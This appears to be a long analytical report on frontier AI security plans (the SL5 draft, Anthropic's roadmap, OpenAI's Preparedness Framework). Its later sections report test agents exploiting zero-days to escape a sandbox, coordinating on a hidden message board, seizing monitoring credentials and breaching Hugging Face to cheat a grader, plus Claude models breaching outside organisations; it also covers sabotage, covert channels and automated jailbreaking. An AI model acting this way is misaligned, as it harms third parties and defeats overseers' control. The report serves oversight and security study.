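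**Network.** The strictest areas of the isolated network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the weights. Traffic between sites on the wider network must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the link. Extra layers of security can be worthless if they share a weakness, and using two makers guards against this.

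For physical security, racks that process the most sensitive models must reduce stray signals that a spy could read. The reduction must be 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, to one ten-billionth of the original power. The rooms around the racks follow an applicable part of ICD 705, US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle the agencies' most sensitive secrets.

**Machine.** AI chips work inside an ordinary computer, called the host, which an attacker might take over. Thiergart and colleagues require the chip itself to block the host from reading the chip's memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory protection depends on the host's processor and Nvidia's commercial threat model excludes physical attacks.

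The plan sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If a site has to be staffed around the clock, that means 336 person-hours a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. Escorting repair crews would take more people. If vetting takes longer than six months, the company must begin it before it decides to activate SL5.

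The plan treats data as part of the supply chain, like hardware, because an attacker can hide something harmful in either. All outside data, including training text, code and even images, must first go to a physically separate holding area for screening, since any of it could contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave.

### Questions that could change the design

Thiergart and colleagues leave some questions open, including whether a private company can vet people well enough. Its staff would fill in a background form modelled on the one for government clearances, but the company could check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. If private vetting proves inadequate, companies will need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation, and they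 don't control how long any of those would take.

Another difficulty is that the draft prohibits direct network connections between Weight Enclaves, so large transfers must travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The authors speculate that sites could, for example, exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. They would reconsider the rule if someone showed that long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. If nobody can show this, the security of the links that the draft does permit, such as one to an office in San Francisco, also looks doubtful.

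Suitable chips may not arrive in time either. Even a chip that runs only approved operations could leak data if an attacker ran individually harmless operations in a harmful order. Chip makers could build in a check on the order of operations, or an AI company could bundle operations into larger units and verify that no combination of these units leaks data. Bundling doesn't depend on the chip makers, but it complicates the company's software.

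The hardest of these problems is detecting hostile content. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's best methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that a research breakthrough may never come. Their detailed rules require human review only of material that the automated system has already set aside, so an attack that the system misses could get through without anyone looking at it. They want companies to record which version of the detector checked each piece of data so that a better one can check it again later, but a model may already have trained on the data by then.

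Vetting, distant links and chips each have a fallback, even if it is slow or expensive. The only fallback for detection is to let in much less outside data, but AI research relies on a lot of that data.

Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager would certify that its building meets the rules. The authors also leave open whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Nevo's live exercises would be one way to test this.

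### When the intruder is the model

Version 0.1 has no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developer did not intend, and relies instead on its defences against states. This seems reasonable for preventing escape, since a model trying to copy itself elsewhere faces the same cap on outgoing data as a thief. The shielded racks also help, because an advanced model might be able to send hidden messages through its hardware's radio emissions, as Version 0.1 notes.

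A model that helps with research can sabotage it without gaining any further access, because it already has permission to write code and report results and can do both badly on purpose. The draft lets a company suspend an employee's access when warning signs appear, but it has no equivalent measure for an AI agent.

The draft proposes removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, to save capacity on the limited outgoing link. This could make oversight harder, because a monitoring system would check that reasoning for bad intentions. The company would therefore have to put the monitor inside the enclave and plan space for it.

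US agencies have since begun to treat the problem separately. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which the AI system is the source. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and to build ways to stop the agents quickly. The practices don't cover actions that an outsider has induced, for instance by planting instructions in a document. The SL5 draft addresses those through its data screening, so the two documents complement each other fairly well.

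The omission is defensible because version 0.1 covers items that take a long time, and a company can write monitoring software faster than it can put up a building. But some choices about AI threats have to be made early. Thiergart and colleagues say that the building rules a company needs depend on whether it is guarding mainly against theft or also against sabotage and AI systems acting on their own. A company that builds for theft alone might have to rebuild later. The plan also assumes that AI will soon run much of the research, so leaving the AI itself for a future version is awkward.

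### Objections and replies

Many engineers worry that SL5 would slow their work too much. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) accepted much of this. She said that the extreme separation of information used in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that the companies rely heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens. She added that few of their engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

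To accommodate these points, the draft allows remote offices on the secure network and uses its own vetting system instead of government clearances. It also allows code that has not had full human review to run in confined areas outside the Weight Enclaves, so researchers can still try out ideas quickly. Inside the enclaves, they can't write code interactively at all. Nobody yet knows how much these measures would slow research, and Anthropic's planned trial of isolated networks addresses only part of the question.

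A more basic doubt is whether any system can stop a state that is determined to get in, and Thiergart doesn't promise that one can. She expects strong security to make attacks much more expensive, and she says that nothing could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely. Containment would give people time to find better solutions. That is a reasonable aim, but the value of SL5 then depends on how people use that time.

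SL5 also protects weights better than ideas. Thiergart notes that a valuable research idea may fit in a couple of lines of code. Even under RAND's strict example of a cap on outgoing data of 400 kilobytes an hour, a 10-kilobyte file would get out in 90 seconds. The cap therefore does almost nothing to protect ideas, and their security depends on the isolated network and the people who know them.

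Thiergart argues that security would still matter if China caught up or released comparable models openly, because AI companies would need to guard against sabotage. Once AI systems do most AI research, she says, progress could speed up so much that a company shut down for weeks might never recover its position. Her argument depends on a rapid acceleration that may not happen. But sabotage would be harmful even without it, and a rival with equally good models would have less reason to steal and more reason to sabotage.

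Finally, critics can object that a private standard depends on a government that has made no promise to help. Thiergart agrees that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together. Only the government and its contractors can get the strongest approved encryption devices or use a programme for trusted chip manufacturing. The draft therefore sets requirements that private companies can meet and notes where government help would be better. Thiergart also suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. These incentives could help with cost and speed, but they wouldn't give a company access to government vetting records.

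### Progress since June 2026

The task force's ideas have started to enter official discussions. In July 2026, NIST held a two-day online workshop as part of its work on standards for secure AI data centres, which the government's AI Action Plan had called for. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on AI705 by Luis Cosio of the task force. AI705 adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres, which the March draft had suggested might be needed.

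A few days later Guo and Tomlinson (2026), the two NIST staff members who chaired the workshop's closing session, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* and took comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats and compares AI data centres with older supercomputing sites to find gaps in security. It does not adopt SL5, so a company could not yet cite a federal standard at that level.

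The task force was also prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a November 2026 recruitment page from a research training programme. The page described the group as a security laboratory, promised a prototype "this year" and listed work on the next version of the standard among the projects open to trainees. Only five weeks of 2026 remained, so the prototype was either nearly ready or would not arrive until 2027.

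On the same page, the task force sought people to test how isolated networks affect researchers' productivity, so it was still looking for evidence on one of the main objections to its plan. It also said that the technology would be needed within one to two years. Counting from November 2026, that is between late 2027 and late 2028, while the task force's own target extends to 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the task force, had already warned that on the default path SL5 would probably come too late for the automation of AI research.

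## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its revisions

AI companies decide whether to build what the SL5 Task Force recommends. Anthropic set out its own goals, with target dates, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026. It has kept a public log of changes to the roadmap, which had twelve entries by late November. Over the same months, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it sold shares to the public for the first time.

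### The pledge that came before

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the protection each one required. The company made a stronger promise in it than in the roadmap, committing to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide that protection in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and introduced the roadmap.

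Anthropic's reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that one developer's restraint may not make the world safer. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said more bluntly, in remarks that Semafor relayed, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

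The argument has some force, since a rival's model can do as much harm as Anthropic's own. But it is weaker for security than for other precautions. A developer does fall behind its competitors if it holds back a model until it can protect the weights, but if it goes ahead and the weights are stolen, those competitors get its model. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

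Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the pledge. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak protections, the situation that prompted the change. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

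The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. In May 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out that the company could change the policy at will, judged its own compliance and faced no outside penalty for a breach except damage to its reputation. That same month, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In the August 2026 risk report, the company still said its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders.

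### Eight goals

Anthropic calls the roadmap's targets "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will openly grade its progress. It wants the targets to act as a "forcing function", public deadlines that get departments to cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities. Anthropic must discuss any missed goals in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

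The company set eight goals in February:

| Goal | Target date | Position on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete |
| Report on how long to retain customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Complete |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
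| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Complete |
| Investigate attacks by users automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Harden security generally ("leveling up across the board") | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic stated how confident it was of meeting several of its goals. It was highly confident of the two April goals, which were only first steps towards further work, and met both roughly on time. It was moderately confident of the goal to find ways around its safeguards, because this was a research problem, and met it almost three months early.

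The Constitution goal had more mixed results. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could use interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) well, and high confidence in the rest of its alignment assessments. In October it reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. But it had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned, and that testing seems to be part of the work in which it had high confidence. The sample is too small to say whether Anthropic's confidence levels are reliable, though outsiders can at least check them.

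The moonshot projects were meant to prepare for the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's list of candidates included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, confidential computing throughout a model's development, extra protection for its most valuable algorithms, and a trial in which even researchers would access models only through a controlled interface. RAND recommends most of these kinds of measures. In April the company chose two other projects, a small-scale secure research environment and a way to verify which model produced an output. It may be pursuing the remaining candidates elsewhere, but the roadmap gives no dates for them.

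Under the "eyes on everything" goal, the company would keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring that already existed in February, including automatic checks on proposed software changes and on how staff use Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The new goal would widen this monitoring considerably. It would also rely on one AI system to monitor another, and if the two share a flaw, the monitor might miss the other's suspicious behaviour.

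The hardening goal is oddly defined, because Anthropic says that security depends on the weakest link but aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. If the company completed 40 items on a hypothetical list of 50, it would meet its goal, but an attacker could still get in if just one of the remaining ten left an opening. The order of the work therefore matters more than the percentage completed, and the target makes sense if the company does the most dangerous items first.

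### Twelve entries in the log

A change to a roadmap can mean that the company learned something, moved staff to more urgent work, finished the job or lowered its ambitions. The table classifies each entry on the public evidence:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Started two moonshot projects | Completion |
| 2 April | Finished its data-retention report | Completion |
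| 5 May | Declined to set a further goal on data retention | Retreat from a public deadline, perhaps not from the work |
| 5 May | Moved the first phase of its extreme-security study from 15 May to 30 September | Reprioritising, with some learning |
| 8 July | Declared its policy proposals complete | Completion |
| 10 July | Reworded the deadline for publishing changes to the Constitution | Clarification, possibly a small retreat |
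| 29 July | Corrected a mistyped date | None of the four |
| 19 October | Reported on both moonshot projects | Completion, except for physical security |
| 19 October | Added goals for data-centre and platform security | Learning |
| 19 October | Declared its red-teaming goal complete | Completion |
| 19 October | Retired the Constitution goal | Part completion, part learning, part retreat |
| 19 October | Added two policy goals | Learning |

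The May decision on data retention shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. Anthropic kept its word, since it had promised only to set a new goal or announce that it would not. It said that a major project on data retention was under way and that internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it. That may well be true, but it is an odd argument from a company that introduced public goals to create such pressure.

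Anthropic had said it would update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the July rewording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, inside or outside the company. If it spends months training the model before deploying it, the public learns of the change months later than the original wording implied.

In October, Anthropic stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a later re-run again flagged nothing. That is a reasonable basis for dropping a duplicate check, but a weaker one if the check was meant to catch rare tampering, because such a check should find nothing most of the time. It is unclear from the public account whether the existing reviews would catch a deliberate attempt to corrupt the data.

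### The isolated network, from doubt to prototype

The study of extreme security is most directly relevant to SL5. Anthropic planned to simulate on a very small scale how its main work would run on isolated networks with a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

On 5 May, ten days before that phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It wanted the same people to work on general hardening instead, which it thought would improve safety more. After early discussions, the company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

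Moving staff to hardening was probably sensible, since Anthropic was reportedly still at or just below SL3 in December. But RAND also advises starting the slow parts of higher security levels early, and this phase was meant to identify those parts, so Anthropic will now learn later which ones they are. The postponement came shortly before the original deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether the study was nearly finished or had barely begun.

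By 19 October Anthropic was more optimistic. It reported that it had built a prototype, explored the systems that would take longest to change, and drawn up an inventory of controls that it had begun putting into production. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It also admitted that it had not focused on the corresponding physical security, "in favor of other work".

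The May scepticism and the October plan don't necessarily conflict, because running a finished model in isolation is much easier than training one or letting researchers experiment there. RAND reached a similar conclusion in its work on secure inference data centres. Anthropic has not announced that its research will move to an isolated network, and "near future" does not specify a date.

The prototype could also help settle the argument over how much SL5 would slow researchers down. Anthropic spent most of its effort on running real workloads in the test environments to measure the effect on productivity, but its log entry gives no result. A 5% slowdown would make objections to isolation much weaker, while a 50% slowdown would make it very hard to persuade any company to adopt isolation voluntarily. Anthropic could publish a figure that would help other developers without helping attackers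 much.

In October Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security to its roadmap, because it was building more of its own data centres and running more software directly on its own machines, without a cloud provider's layer in between. A cloud company guards the buildings where it rents out computing, but a developer that builds its own data centres becomes responsible for guarding them. Physical security can be harder to add later, because shielding, guarded rooms and separate cabling may have to be part of a building's design.

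### Checking which model is speaking

Anthropic's other moonshot project deals with sabotage. An intruder might alter Claude's weights or swap in a modified model, so that Claude worked for someone else while appearing normal. If the altered model also wrote code for its successor, the damage could spread to later models.

When Anthropic chose the project in April, it called its proposed defence "provable inference". Inference means running a trained model. Anthropic would sign each output in a way that ties it to a specific set of weights. A digital signature is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

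A signature alone doesn't show which weights produced the message, because an intruder who controls the machine might get it to sign the output of a different model. The system also needs evidence about the computation. One possible method is to rerun some requests on a separate machine with a trusted copy of the weights and compare the results. Another is to have secure hardware certify which weights it has loaded. Anthropic hasn't said in its log which method it uses. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could give enough assurance, and the word "provable" suggested something narrower.

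If a company uses the first method, its effectiveness depends on how many outputs it checks. Suppose that it reruns 1% of them at random and that every altered output it reruns exposes the swap. (The 1% is invented.) The chance of detection is then one minus 0.99 raised to the number of altered outputs:

| Altered outputs | Chance of detecting the swap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

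An intruder who replaced the model for everyone would be caught almost immediately, but one who altered ten carefully chosen answers, perhaps in a safety test, would usually go undetected. The company should therefore check its most sensitive work more often.

By October Anthropic had a prototype that could check whether outputs came from a specific set of weights, and it was running on production systems. Anthropic had also introduced signing for all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and write. The signing had already caught one very rare fault, which turned out to be harmless. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that the system can detect an error nobody planted, but a capable intruder would be much harder to detect because they would try to hide.

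Inference verification does nothing to stop theft, since a thief can run a stolen model on machines without verification. It also can't detect a problem that was already in the weights when the company approved them. If someone poisoned the training data, the system would correctly confirm that the poisoned model had produced the answer. The SL5 draft covers more of that risk because it includes screening of outside data.

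### Twenty-four contests with human testers

Anthropic's clearest numerical result comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company uses classifiers, which are separate AI filters, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, ways of wording or arranging requests that get past such defences. Its February goal was to have an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all of those outsiders combined.

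The company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used the same eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

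The 24 trials are not independent, because each question appears three times and successive classifiers may share weaknesses. The result still favours the system. With 23 wins and one tie, it must have won seven questions against all three classifiers and the eighth against two. If each question were a coin toss, the system would win all eight only once in 256 attempts. The best human submission is also a fairly demanding comparison, since it comes from the whole pool of participants.

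The February goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic described covers only biological ones. It is unclear from the log whether the automated system had learned from earlier human submissions. If it had, its result would be less impressive but just as useful. Anthropic also designed, ran and scored the test itself. It plans to publish more detail, and a qualified outsider with access to the submissions could check the scoring in a reasonable time.

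The comparison measures how well Anthropic can attack its own filters. It doesn't show how well the filters now resist attack, which depends on whether Anthropic fixes the weaknesses the system finds and whether the fixes last. A tool that beats the best human jailbreaks in two days would also be valuable to a thief, so it belongs on the list of assets to protect.

### When Claude became the intruder

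In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had configured the evaluations wrongly, and the incidents dated back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

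People disagreed about what the incidents revealed. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The distinction between misconfiguration and misaligned goals matters less for security planning than it might seem. A real company is still breached if the model thought it was in a test, and a boundary that fails when someone misconfigures it is weak whatever the model intended.

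Besides correcting the settings, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. No pledge required Anthropic to pause, but it had stated in April that it was free to do so.

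None of this appears in the roadmap's log. The only July entries after the policy proposals concern the wording on the Constitution and the mistyped date, and the log has no entries for August or September. In October Anthropic attributed its new security goals to its data-centre expansion. The deadline for "eyes on everything", the goal most relevant to the problem, is still 1 January 2027.

The omission could be innocent. The log records changes to goals, and the company may have judged that its existing goals already covered the problem. It may also have been able to act faster outside the roadmap. But someone who read only the log would not know that the insider threat it describes, an AI system acting beyond its authority, had occurred. Such an incident should lead to a recorded review, even if the reviewers decide that nothing needs to change.

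### Who marks the work

Anthropic sets the roadmap's goals, decides when it has met them and reports on them publicly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because the company can change the policy at any time. He expects the roadmap and the risk reports to have some influence, but sees nothing likely to bind the company in an important way.

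Among other things, Calvin criticizes version 3.0 of the policy and a weaker compliance framework that, he says, has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by citing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content very strictly. Those decisions are better evidence of good intentions than any published goal, but an outsider can't infer from them what the company will do the next time a security deadline and a product launch need the same engineers.

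Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Thousands of people could therefore notice if the public version were misleading, and the policy protects staff who report breaches. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

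The November share sale put those checks under more strain. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and its employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shares supports them.

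Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might unite against the trust in a dispute over safety. Such a dispute may never happen, but it is still a problem for the roadmap that the employees who can read the full version, and would be best placed to object, now have a large financial interest in the company's share price.

### The deadline and the assumption behind it

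Anthropic has thought since February that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, and lists those for moonshot projects, internal monitoring, red-teaming, automated investigations, policy proposals and alignment audits. The list omits the general hardening of its systems, due on 1 July 2027.

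If early 2027 means January to March, the hardening deadline falls three to six months after the capability might arrive. Work finished before then would reduce the exposure, which is why Anthropic moved staff to this goal in May. But the company hasn't set an earlier deadline, so the gap remains in the plan.

Anthropic also plans weaker protection than it recommends. For AI that can automate research to this degree, it recommends that all frontier developers have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it says it can't promise to follow that recommendation alone. Its plan for the same threshold consists of the moonshot projects, monitoring and other measures in the roadmap. Anthropic could therefore meet every goal on time and still fall short of the security it considers adequate.

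The capability assumption has since become less certain. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research in key fields. By autumn, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks, by the company's measure. In a share-sale filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Anthropic added that AI could speed up its research faster than the company could develop, test and introduce security measures.

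By 10 November, Anthropic was treating the threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024, as met, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that Anthropic based this judgement on expected progress and the company's overall acceleration, and that no current Claude model has crossed the threshold by itself.

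Declaring a threshold met before any model crosses it is good practice, because it gives the company time to prepare. But version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a model that can accelerate research this much, and a determination about the company as a whole that names no model might not trigger that rule. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, and UA.News reports that the company was considering a further update to preserve human control over how it develops models.

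The public roadmap was still out of date on 24 November. Its latest entry was from 19 October, and its passage on current capabilities was dated 22 February. The forecast of early 2027 had not changed since May, and the list of expected achievements still included the Constitution measures that Anthropic had retired as a goal. On 10 November, the date of the filing, the company had 52 days until its monitoring deadline and almost eight months until its hardening deadline.

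## OpenAI's capability thresholds and the breaches of 2026

Anthropic puts dates on its security goals, while OpenAI relies mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's models went from the lower cybersecurity threshold to the higher one in about seven months of 2026. In July, partway through that period, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

### Six proposals from 2024

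OpenAI's earlier long-range proposals for security had no thresholds. In May 2024, the company proposed six measures in a post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It wanted AI chips that could prove they were genuine and keep model weights encrypted until a chip loaded them. It also wanted AI systems that could work offline, isolated from other customers of the same cloud provider. Data centres would have two-person rules and perhaps remote "kill switches" to isolate a site or wipe its data. The other three measures were audits designed for AI, the use of AI in defence, and research into how the protections might fail.

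OpenAI was defending against skilled outsiders with strategic aims and against insiders who might misuse their access, such as a cloud provider's engineers or data-centre technicians. The post describes AI as something to protect and as a tool for defenders, but never as a possible attacker.

OpenAI gave no dates for the six measures, so nobody can say whether any are late. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it reported that it was "exploring novel controls" (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026 it was introducing isolated test environments and stronger encryption for weights, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was 27 months after it had proposed similar measures. That October it began training its best models offline, mainly to contain the models rather than to prevent theft.

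### Two levels of danger

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The version of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity, the two thresholds are:

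| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal deployment |
| Critical | Turn unknown flaws into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |

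An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI came close to predicting the breaches of 2026. In its entry for the High threshold, it warned about models that could get round monitoring or sandboxes, the isolated environments in which a company runs a model's code. Such a model could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But the matching safeguards applied to "large-scale internal deployment", which does not obviously include a test or an experiment with a research model that the company never plans to release.

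In April 2025, OpenAI had not written a standard for the Critical level, so there was none to prepare for. It promised instead to halt development until it had written one. Such a pause is useful, but the rule lets the company put off designing the standard until a dangerous model already exists.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI began preparing for the High threshold before it treated any model as having reached it. It said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, after tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

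OpenAI produced most of the published evidence itself, but the results are hard to dismiss. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system.

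Suppose that OpenAI had treated High as the signal to start building whatever Critical would require. The table shows when measures with different lead times would have been ready:

| Lead time | Ready if begun in February 2026 | Compared with Critical on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | August 2026 | Just in time |
| 12 months | February 2027 | 5 months late |
| 24 months | February 2028 | 17 months late |
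| 36 months | February 2029 | 29 months late |

A company could meet the six-month deadline with new monitoring software or tighter permissions, and could barely meet it with the fastest version of RAND's SL3 programme. New chips and shielded buildings would have come far too late. To have a 36-month project ready for Astra, OpenAI would have had to start in September 2023, three months before it published the first version of the framework. The infrastructure post of May 2024 came 28 months before the Critical threshold, early enough for some slow measures if OpenAI had given them start dates.

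The seven-month interval is a single observation, and the next could be much longer or shorter. But the framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so OpenAI can't rely on another threshold as a warning about still more capable models.

OpenAI never applied its halt rule in full. In August it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. By the time it confirmed the level 25 days later, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. This is consistent with the framework's text, but it means that OpenAI both wrote the missing standard and judged that it had met it, in less than a month and while a major product awaited release.

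### Agents under test break into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI reduced their usual refusals and left out safeguards that it applies to the versions customers use. Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

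The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in software that served their test environment. They then looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains a detailed chronology, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alarm of 27 June:

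| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents on an improvised message board |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, security staff close some gaps and restart the tests; agents regain internet access |
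| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, then says so publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also reached systems belonging to other companies' customers. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

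Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI contacted it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

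OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had entered Hugging Face. Its staff had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the intrusion and had an alarm two weeks before it. An internal team knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not, so a faster alarm alone would not have fixed the problem.

### What the investigations found

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Most of the missed warnings fall outside those dates, so the public account of them comes largely from OpenAI. The company admits enough embarrassing mistakes to make that account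 fairly credible, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the marking system would also check how they had found it.

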